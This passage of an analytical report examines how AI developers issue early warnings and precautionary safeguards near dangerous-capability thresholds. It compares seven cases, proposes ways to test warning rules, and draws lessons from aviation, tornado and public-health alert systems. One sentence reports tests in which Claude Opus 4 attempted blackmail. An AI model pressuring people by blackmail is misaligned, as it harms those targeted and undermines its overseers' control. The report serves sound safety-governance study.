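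Google says the new method assesses likely real-world harm more directly than the old one, which looked mainly at capability. Google DeepMind (2025) described the change as sharpening the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Google could well be right, since solving separate challenges is easier than carrying out a whole attack. But it changed both the test and the threshold within months of a model solving nearly all of the old test's challenges, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was still some way below the original CCL.

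In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported the alert again. According to the passage as reproduced by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, the model's cyber capabilities had increased but were still below the CCL. By then the alert had been active for at least nine months, and Google had neither found that a model had crossed the CCL nor lifted the alert. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticized the card for summarizing the safety tests only briefly, without details.

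An alert that every new model triggers no longer provides much information. A second alert threshold closer to the CCL, or simply a published estimate of how far away the CCL is, would be more informative. The existing threshold may also give less notice than it used to. The 2025 card described alert thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs, whereas version 3.1 of the framework places them only "marginally earlier".

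In July 2026, Google restricted access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds flaws in software. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* links the restriction to the risk that attackers could use the same skill, but does not mention the alert threshold.

### Deep Think and the nearest thing to a stand-down

Deep Think also set off an alert for CBRN weapons because it showed enough technical knowledge for some stages of some attack scenarios. Google could not yet tell whether the model had reached the CCL, and the card listed that question as "More evaluation needed".

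Google released the model anyway, on 1 August 2025, with many of the safeguards the model would have needed if it had reached the CCL. Google blocked dangerous answers, monitored for misuse, suspended abusive accounts and tested whether people could get round these measures. In an internal safety case, it argued that the safeguards dealt with the risks it had identified. The security of the model's weights already met the level the framework recommended for the CCL.

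By November, further analysis had satisfied Google that Deep Think was below the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro then didn't reach the CBRN alert threshold, though the company kept its safeguards as a precaution. This is the only one of the seven cases in which the developer concluded that the model it had doubts about was below the threshold, and in which a later model no longer triggered the warning.

Weaker performance in newer models doesn't explain why the warning ended. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology benchmarks and about equally well on a test of virology troubleshooting. By November, Google had more evidence, including expert attempts to get harmful help from the model and early results from an outside laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had also rewritten the definition of the CBRN CCL in September. It isn't clear whether the added evidence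 or the new definition ended the warning.

The November report also describes a formal status for uncertain cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Google applies safeguards to these models because they might be at the CCL. If Google used the label consistently and published each use, outsiders could count how often the labelled models turned out to be at the CCL.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with precautionary ASL-3 protections. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the model's system card as reporting "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". The protections included defences against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get round a model's refusals.

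Newman and colleagues mention these protections alongside tests in which the model attempted blackmail. The protections would do little to prevent blackmail by the model, since they are meant to stop people from misusing or stealing it.

Anthropic appears never to have determined whether Opus 4 itself had crossed the threshold. With the safeguards in place, it had little practical reason to find out. Precautionary designation is convenient for the developer in this way, but it also meant that nobody learned whether the original tests had been too cautious.

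### OpenAI's biology notice and ChatGPT agent

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology. It outlined plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, bring in outside experts and tighten security. On 17 July, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

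In the notice, OpenAI correctly predicted its own decision to apply the High designation, but this does not show that it correctly predicted the system's capability. OpenAI applied the designation as a precaution, without definite evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

More than thirteen months later, the company was still unsure. Its system card for Astra calls the High designation in biology precautionary and says laboratory trials "may ultimately change this conclusion". The card includes the indicative scores missing from OpenAI's framework, so outsiders can see how the company reached its decision.

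| What the test covers | Indicative score for High | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model trained to refuse may still be able to answer correctly. Astra exceeds the indicative score on three of the four tests when refusals count as successes, and on two when they don't. The rule is sensible as a precaution, but it gives an upper limit on the model's ability rather than a best estimate. OpenAI also suspects that the two tests of hands-on know-how and unpublished protocols are nearly too easy to measure further improvement, and may retire them.

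None of these tests involves anyone working in a laboratory, so better scores on them can't settle the question. The precaution will probably remain in place until a trial does, because each new model tends to contain at least as much knowledge as the last.

OpenAI used four newer tests of biological design and prediction for the Critical level in biology. Astra was below the indicative score on all of them. The company admits that indicative scores are difficult to set and treats these as preliminary. It based them on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, in one case, a comparison with simple predictions from existing data.

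### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described the designation as precautionary. OpenAI applied the safeguards from launch.

Stronger models soon made it unimportant whether GPT-5.3-Codex had actually reached High. By August, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High without describing this as a precaution. When testing Astra, it retired two of the tests it had used to identify High models, because models were scoring too well on them. If GPT-5.3-Codex was below High, its designation was probably only a few months early.

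The precautionary High designation also helped OpenAI prepare for Astra. The company improved its cyber safeguards with each launch after February and built Astra's on top of them. Just under seven months passed between the designation and the Critical finding. If OpenAI had waited for proof that a model was High, it would have had less time to improve those safeguards before Astra.

### Mythos 5

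Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 rather than CB-2, but added protections against novel weapons as well as known ones.

Anthropic's decision that the model was below CB-2 formally settled the question, but the extra protections suggest that it wasn't certain, or that it thought the remaining risk deserved attention anyway. It added them without issuing a warning, since it declared no separate stage for a model near CB-2.

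### The cases compared

| Case | Evidence at the time | What the developer declared | What it did at once | Time until settled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, cyber (August 2026) | Internal tests and expert judgement | Could not rule out Critical | Paused non-compliant work, widened monitoring | 25 days | Critical; released two days later with limits |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber (spring 2025) | Score on a cyber benchmark | Alert threshold passed, CCL not reached | Tested more often, sped up safeguards | Still open after at least nine months | Later models also met the alert |
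| Deep Think, CBRN (August 2025) | Knowledge useful in some stages of an attack | Alert threshold reached, CCL undecided | Released with extra safeguards | Less than four months | CCL not reached; safeguards kept |
| Claude Opus 4, weapons (May 2025) | Greater risk in parts of acquiring a biological weapon | ASL-3 protections as a precaution | Applied them at release | Apparently never | Protections in force from release |
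| ChatGPT agent, biology (June and July 2025) | Models approaching High | Notice in June, precautionary High in July | Strengthened safeguards, expanded tests | High designation within weeks; capability still in doubt in September 2026 | Later models also treated as High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber (February 2026) | High could not be excluded | Precautionary High | Applied safeguards at launch | Overtaken by stronger models within months | Safeguards became the basis for Astra's |
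| Mythos 5, novel weapons (June 2026) | Large help to well-resourced attackers | CB-2 not reached | Added protections anyway | Decided at once | Threshold since revised |

### Rules, choices and delays

Only Google's two alerts came from a rule that set both the trigger and the kind of response in advance. Google had committed to alert thresholds before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it keeps their values private, so outsiders cannot verify its claim that this model was the first to reach one.

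OpenAI's framework requires early work on safeguards, but no rule required the company to make its concerns public in June 2025 or August 2026. Anthropic's extra protections for Opus 4 and Mythos 5 were also voluntary.

The discretionary warning about Astra had the most visible effects. But Astra was close to a much higher threshold than Gemini 2.5 Pro was, and OpenAI had just had a break-in, so this is weak evidence that a company's judgement works better than a rule. The public record is also biased in favour of discretion, because it includes the warnings companies chose to give but not any they withheld. A published rule would let outsiders notice a missing warning.

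Astra is the only one of the seven whose developer reported delaying its release. For Deep Think, Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, the developers had safeguards ready at launch, so a precautionary designation was a relatively small burden. They may have delayed the models without announcing it while they built those safeguards, so the lack of reported delays doesn't prove that warning early is a small burden.

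### What critics said, and how the companies answered

Newman and colleagues, who work on AI security at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, welcomed Google's disclosure of the cyber alert. But they found it "chilling" that the company alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds, as independent bodies do for food and medicines. They also argue that a response plan must include the option of not releasing a model.

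Google has since partly met the first of these demands. Independent groups used their own methods to test an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google considered similar enough to the final one. Their findings informed Google's decision about the CCLs, but Google still made that decision itself, so the central objection stands.

Other criticism was about missing information. Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who called the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card "meager" and "worrisome". Google partly answered this criticism by promising a further report, and the May update described the tests in detail. Publishing that detail before the release would have answered the criticism better.

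OpenAI was criticised in the same period for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1. It replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks. However, OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. The reply is reasonable if the stronger models have been tested thoroughly and the weaker one has no unusual skills, but it also lets the developer decide which models are important enough to require a warning.

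OpenAI largely accepts a different complaint about the limits on Astra, that restricting the model's cyber skills also stops some businesses and public agencies from using it to find and fix their own weaknesses while attacks using AI are increasing. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that the same capabilities could make attackers more effective without the right safeguards. The company expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work unrelated to security, and planned to loosen them as it learned which interruptions were unnecessary.

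## Testing whether the warnings work

Of the seven models that developers warned about or took precautions over, only Astra was confirmed to have crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. One case can't show whether a warning system works, and waiting for more real crossings is dangerous. A developer can instead test its warning stage deliberately, but it first has to decide what counts as success.

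### What to score

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Crossings with no earlier warning, divided by all crossings | Nobody looks closely at models that set off no warning |
| False alarms | Warnings with no crossing within a set period, divided by all warnings | A pause after the warning can prevent the crossing |
| Lead time | Days from the warning to the first model version over the threshold | The developer may count up to its own announcement instead |
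| Action | Duties that staff completed on time, divided by all the duties the warning triggered | The developer may count a decision as an action |

Small differences in definition can change these figures a lot. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia examined 31 years of American tornado warnings. Until October 2007, the National Weather Service counted a tornado as detected even if the warning came when it was already on the ground. It also entered a lead time of zero for every tornado it missed, so the official average lead time rose for years just because forecasters were warning of more tornadoes. When they did warn in advance, the average lead time stayed at about 19 minutes between 1986 and 2011.

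An AI developer could make the same mistakes. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its warning about Astra to a finding of Critical, but those days aren't lead time. Astra may already have been over the threshold on the day of the warning, which would mean there was no lead time.

Counting a warning as a false alarm requires a time limit, because almost any warning comes true if people wait long enough. In the eight-hour example, if the trend holds, a model that just reaches the warning level should have a successor over the mandatory threshold in five to seven and a half months, so eight months would be a fair limit. If the developer stops training because of the warning, the outcome should count as unknown, since a useful warning would otherwise be counted as a false alarm.

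Misses are the hardest to count. Developers run further tests only on models that set off a warning, so a miss can stay hidden until someone uses the model to do harm. To estimate the miss rate, a developer has to fully assess some models that set off no warning, preferably chosen at random.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose a developer makes 12 assessments, and the model is near the threshold in only one of them. If the test catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 20% of the others, most of its warnings will be wrong.

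If 100 developers did the same, they would make 1,200 assessments, with 100 true cases and 1,100 others. The test would flag 90 of the true cases and 220 of the others. Only 90 of the 310 warnings, or 29%, would be correct.

Warnings are right much more often if they also require a positive result from a second, independent test that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Both tests flag 81 true cases and 22 others, so about 79% of warnings are right. But requiring both means missing 19 true cases, compared with 10 for the first test alone.

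The improvement depends on the two checks being independent. If both use similar questions, the second may repeat the first one's errors. If the second check confirmed half of the false flags instead of a tenth, only 42% of warnings would be right.

A developer can avoid the extra misses by starting the warning stage when the first test is positive and using the second test to decide whether to go further. Most warnings would still be wrong, but with the invented losses in the earlier table, that is acceptable if the warning stage imposes only light duties.

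The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common true cases are. If three of the 12 assessments were true cases, 60% of the warnings from the same first test would be correct. So a run of false alarms while models are well below a threshold doesn't show that the test is bad.

A short record proves very little about a developer's detection rate or its false-flag rate. If a developer has crossed five thresholds and warned before each one, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence, because a developer with that rate would warn before all five about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Showing a rate of at least 90% would take 29 successes in a row. A developer with no false flags in 11 safe assessments could still have a false-flag rate of 24%. No single developer is likely to have enough crossings soon, so companies have good reason to pool their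 records.

### Replaying the rule on past models

A replay applies the warning rule to models that already exist, in the order in which they appeared.

1. The developer writes down the whole rule, including the tests, the number of runs, the token budget, the treatment of cheating and the warning level.
2. Staff list every model version by the date it first existed inside the company, including versions that the company never released.
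3. They apply the rule to each version in turn, using only the scores and trend estimates they had on that date.
4. A separate group, which doesn't know which versions set off a warning, uses all the evidence now available to date the first crossing of the mandatory threshold.
5. Comparing the two sets of dates gives the misses, false alarms and lead times.

AISI's 32-step simulated attack allows a very small retrospective test of warning rules, with the first complete attack standing in for the mandatory threshold. A rule that triggered a warning when a model averaged 16 steps would have triggered one for Claude Opus 4.6, about two months before the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the attack. A rule that required an average of 24 steps would have given no warning, even though three-quarters of the way through the attack seems a sensible point for one. Mythos Preview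 averaged only 22 steps across the same ten attempts in which it first completed the attack.

The 16-step rule is easy to pick now that the outcomes are known. A rule that flags models by coin flip has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five cases right, and a developer that tries 30 such rules has about a 61% chance of finding at least one with a perfect record. The developer should therefore choose its rule using models up to a certain date and score it only on later ones.

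Old scores may also understate a model's abilities if evaluators failed to draw out its best performance. If the old versions still exist, the developer can retest them with today's methods and run the replay twice, once with each set of scores. The original scores show what staff would have known at the time. The developer can use the gap between the two sets to measure e, the allowance in the buffer formula, instead of guessing it.

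An outsider can replay a rule only if it contains numbers. The Future of Life Institute compared the thresholds in developers' 2025 frameworks and found that most were qualitative. It found no clear link between Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests. xAI was the exception. Its limits required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. Outsiders with access to the tests could replay those limits. But xAI hadn't tied them to particular threats or safeguards, so a replay would show when a model exceeded a limit but not whether that was dangerous.

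### Staging a finding

A warning rule that works perfectly when replayed on past results is still useless if staff ignore the warning. A developer can test whether they respond by running an exercise in which it gives them an invented result and watches what they do.

1. A small control group, preferably including an outsider, writes a realistic report on a model version. The main score is slightly over the warning level and one retest is slightly under it.
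2. The group sends the report through the usual channel, ideally in the week before a launch. Staff know that exercises happen but not when.
3. The group records when somebody reads the report, when somebody declares a warning, when the people responsible hear about it and when access to the model changes.
4. Partway through, it adds a difficulty, such as a manager who wants one more retest before restricting anything.
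5. It compares the times with the deadlines in the policy, and the company publishes the results.

Some staged reports should describe models safely below the level, because otherwise staff can pass every exercise by always declaring a warning. The control group also needs a way to stop an invented finding from reaching a regulator or the press as a real one.

A tabletop discussion shows whether people know the procedure. Restricting a real model for an hour is a better test, because access controls can fail in ways nobody in the discussion would think of. An exercise still can't reproduce the pressure of a real warning, since no launch is at stake, so good results should count for less than bad ones.

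### Auditing the level and the record

Replays and exercises are only as honest as the company that runs them. An outside auditor can check both, along with the everyday record.

1. The auditor obtains the warning level, the date the company set it and the calculation behind it, then repeats the calculation.
2. It compares the list of training runs with the list of tests. A model version with no test result is a finding in itself.
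3. It retests a random sample of the versions that set off no warning, using its own elicitation methods.
4. For each past warning, it looks for dated evidence that staff carried out every duty, such as access logs.
5. It checks that the company gave a reason for each change to the level before applying it.

The auditor needs a fairly large sample. If the auditor retests ten versions and finds none over the level, as many as 26% of all such versions could still be over it, by the same calculation as for ten failed attacks.

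Developers' policies promise little testing of their warnings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them. They scored only the written frameworks, so some companies may do more than they promise.

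Auditors in older industries have an easier job than auditors of AI warning levels would. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that companies in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation usually have to test for conditions defined in advance, and that outside inspectors check them repeatedly. For example, the US nuclear regulator expects operators to show that the yearly risk of core damage is below one in ten thousand per reactor. An inspector can compare a plant's safety analysis with that figure, while an auditor of a warning level defined only in words would mostly be checking somebody's opinion.

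No AI developer or testing institute appears to have published a replay, an exercise or an outside audit of a warning stage. OpenAI came closest to a replay when it ran its new monitoring on the July break-in, but it was testing alerts about a model's behaviour, on a single incident it already knew about. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished tests three days late, which resembles one part of an audit, although the company was checking itself. The best evidence on two-stage warnings therefore comes from fields that have used them for decades.

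### Advisories in the cockpit

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of nearby aircraft in two stages. It estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. A *traffic advisory* comes first, when 20 to 48 seconds remain, depending on the settings. Slides from 2024 by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, list its purposes as helping the crew see the other aircraft and preparing them for the next stage. Pilots must not manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory. A *resolution advisory*, at 15 to 35 seconds, tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed.

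The traffic advisory is almost purely a warning, since pilots have a limited duty when it sounds and are explicitly barred from doing more. It is triggered by the time remaining, so a faster approach sets it off at a greater distance, just as the buffer formula lowers the warning level when capability grows faster.

The testing before TCAS entered service was also thorough. An FAA booklet describes millions of computer simulations, followed by about 900 hours of scheduled flights in 1982 with the displays hidden from the pilots. Engineers used the recordings to assess how often advisories came and whether they were suitable. Pilots could not see the displays and act on them until 1987, when testing continued for another 1,200 hours. An AI developer could copy the hidden phase with little effort by running a new warning rule alongside its existing procedure for a year, with the new rule's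 warnings hidden from decision-makers.

Analysts concluded from radar records that 90% of resolution advisories would require a height change of less than 300 feet. In service, pilots often changed height by much more, which disrupted air traffic control and led to a redesign. Similarly, replaying a warning rule on old models can't show how people will react to the warnings.

False alarms remain common in aircraft collision warnings. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, studied 36,689 resolution advisories around five US urban areas and found that about three-quarters probably resulted from normal, safe separation between aircraft. These false alarms did less harm than they might have because around 80% of the advisories in the common situations Olszta and Olson classified required little or no change of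 course. This supports attaching light duties to a warning that will often be wrong.

However, pilots don't reliably obey the warnings that matter. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international controllers' federation, cites a study of a year of European radar data in which crews followed only 38% of resolution advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. A 2022 edition of the European study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, also concludes that crews often don't follow the advisories correctly.

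How well people appear to follow warnings depends partly on how compliance is measured. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied with collision-avoidance advisories for 96.6% of their duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme helped, while a change to the traffic display made no significant difference. These findings suggest that AI developers should run exercises and count a duty as done only when staff have done all of it.

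Aviation has advantages that AI developers lack. Engineers can study tens of thousands of collision-avoidance advisories, and each encounter between aircraft is over within a minute or so. Pilots are also on board, so ignoring a warning endangers them as much as their passengers. An AI company that ignores a warning may never learn that the warning was correct, and most of the harm could fall on people outside the company.

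### Tornado watches and warnings

The US weather service has a two-stage system with an even longer public record. A national centre issues a *watch* for a large area, usually for four to eight hours, when severe storms are likely. Local offices issue a *warning* for a smaller area when they believe a tornado is imminent or already there.

Krocak and Brooks, in *The Influence of Weather Watch Type on the Quality of Tornado Warnings*, studied about 14,000 tornadoes and 29,000 warnings from late 2007 to 2017. From 2008 to 2012, forecasters warned in advance of 76% of tornadoes inside tornado watches, but only 52% of those inside severe thunderstorm watches. The average lead time was 5.5 minutes for warnings outside any watch and 15.1 minutes for those inside the most serious type of watch.

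This is the most direct evidence that a first stage may improve the second. But Krocak and Brooks say they can't tell whether a watch makes local forecasters more alert and quicker to act, or whether tornadoes are easier to predict when the weather already points to them, which is when the national centre issues watches. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if its safeguards were ready sooner when it had given a warning, because it might have given warnings only in the clearest cases.

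The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that watches had no direct effect on casualties, though they thought watches helped to save lives as part of the warning process, according to a passage from their book quoted by TraderPlanet. They also found no further reduction in casualties once the lead time passed 15 minutes. More lead time will probably stop helping at some point in AI development too, but much later, because safeguards for a model can take months, while people need only minutes to reach shelter.

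The effect of false alarms is more disputed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used differences in false-alarm ratios across the United States to explain tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that an otherwise similar tornado would cause 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They infer that people respond less when warnings are often wrong, but they didn't observe anyone's response.

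For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people shortly after tornado warnings or tornadoes in their counties. Over the previous five years, 74% of tornado warnings had been false. People in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, even though that share didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, so this finding is suggestive rather than conclusive.

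Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), however, found in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict protective action in the southeastern states. The casualty figures are a serious reason to worry about false alarms, but the surveys don't settle how the effect works, or even whether it exists everywhere. An AI company's staff could learn to ignore warnings faster than a town's residents do, because they are few, they hear of every warning and they usually find out that nothing happened.

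A stricter standard for issuing warnings can reduce false alarms but also increase misses. In 2012 the weather service shortened its standard warnings and apparently put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. The false-alarm ratio fell, but so did the share of tornadoes with an advance warning, from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2016. Average lead time also fell, to under 16 minutes. Brooks and Correia interpret these changes mainly as the result of a stricter standard, not a better system. Raising an AI warning level would have the same effect, so a developer's false alarms should be judged together with its misses.

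Tornado forecasters do worst in the cases that most resemble a new AI threshold. *Analyzing Tornado Warning Performance during Individual Storm Life Cycles* (Chamberlain, Flournoy and colleagues, 2023) matched 3,991 tornadoes from major outbreaks to the storms that produced them. In storms with several tornadoes, forecasters gave advance warning of 67.7% of the first ones and 84.9% of those in the middle. When a storm produced only one tornado, they gave advance warning about 56% of the time. An AI developer can't assume that its average success at warning will apply to the first crossing of each capability threshold.

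AI developers also have different incentives from storm forecasters, because they profit from their models and can stop training them, while forecasters gain nothing from a storm and can't slow it down. When a storm warning is wrong, residents bear most of the harm, whether the error is a false alarm or a miss. With AI, a false alarm harms the developer, while much of the harm from a miss falls on the public.

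### Graded alarms in the laboratory

Unlike tornado records, experiments can show what would have happened without a first stage. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people do a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers for a signal. An automatic monitor alerted them with colours or synthetic speech that indicated how likely a signal was. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

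Later results are mixed. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) again gave people two tasks at once, and compared graded alarms with on-off ones. People trusted and complied with the graded alarms more, and did better at both tasks with them. But when Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots watch for air traffic while doing a tracking task, three alert levels were no better than two.

Extra levels probably help when they give people information they can use. Participants in these experiments had only seconds to divide their attention and saw many alarms in a session, so they could learn how far to trust each level. A company's safety staff have days or weeks to examine the evidence behind a warning, which makes the label itself less useful. They may also see only one or two warnings a year. The experiments give some support to graded alarms, but they don't show how many levels a developer should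 use.

### A terror alert that never went down

In March 2002, the United States introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. It rose to orange several times, often with little public explanation of the evidence or of what people should do. A government task force reported in 2009 that the public had little confidence in the system, and the government replaced it in April 2011.

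The new system began with two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". Each alert ended on a set date unless officials decided to extend it. Google's cyber alert, which was still active after at least nine months, has a similar problem to the old yellow level. It would help to set a date by which somebody has to justify continuing an AI warning, though the warning shouldn't lapse by itself.

It is nearly impossible to judge whether terror alerts were accurate. If no attack follows, the alert may have been false, or it may have deterred the attackers. Much of the evidence was also secret. AI developers can be more open about their evidence, since they can usually publish a model's test scores without revealing how to misuse it. But if a developer responds to a warning by stopping or restricting the model and no harm follows, it is still hard to tell whether the warning was false or the response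 prevented the harm.

### The missing middle level in public health

The International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease, let the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declare a "public health emergency of international concern". For years this was the only formal alarm, and it had no intermediate levels.

On 22 and 23 January 2020, the WHO's emergency committee was divided over the new coronavirus, with some members thinking it was too early to declare an emergency. The committee suggested that the WHO consider a more graded system with an intermediate alert. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. A developer is in the same situation when its tests can't show which side of the threshold a model is on.

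Supporters of an intermediate alert argued that it would let countries start preparing before the evidence was complete. Sceptics feared that another level would confuse people or give a divided committee an excuse to delay the full alarm. In May 2021, a committee reviewing the treaty recommended a separate notice for events that fell short of an emergency. Governments then discussed an "early action alert" in negotiations, but the amendments they adopted in 2024 left it out and instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency".

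The record doesn't show which side was right. The WHO declared only eight such emergencies between 2009 and 2024. AI developers can expect a number much closer to that than to the thousands of tornadoes. The sceptics' fear also applies to any AI warning stage that has no deadline. Outbreaks give clearer feedback, though, because cases and deaths eventually show how serious they were.

A developer that reports its own model is in much the same position as a country that reports an outbreak early. The country can lose trade and visitors, while its neighbours gain time to prepare.
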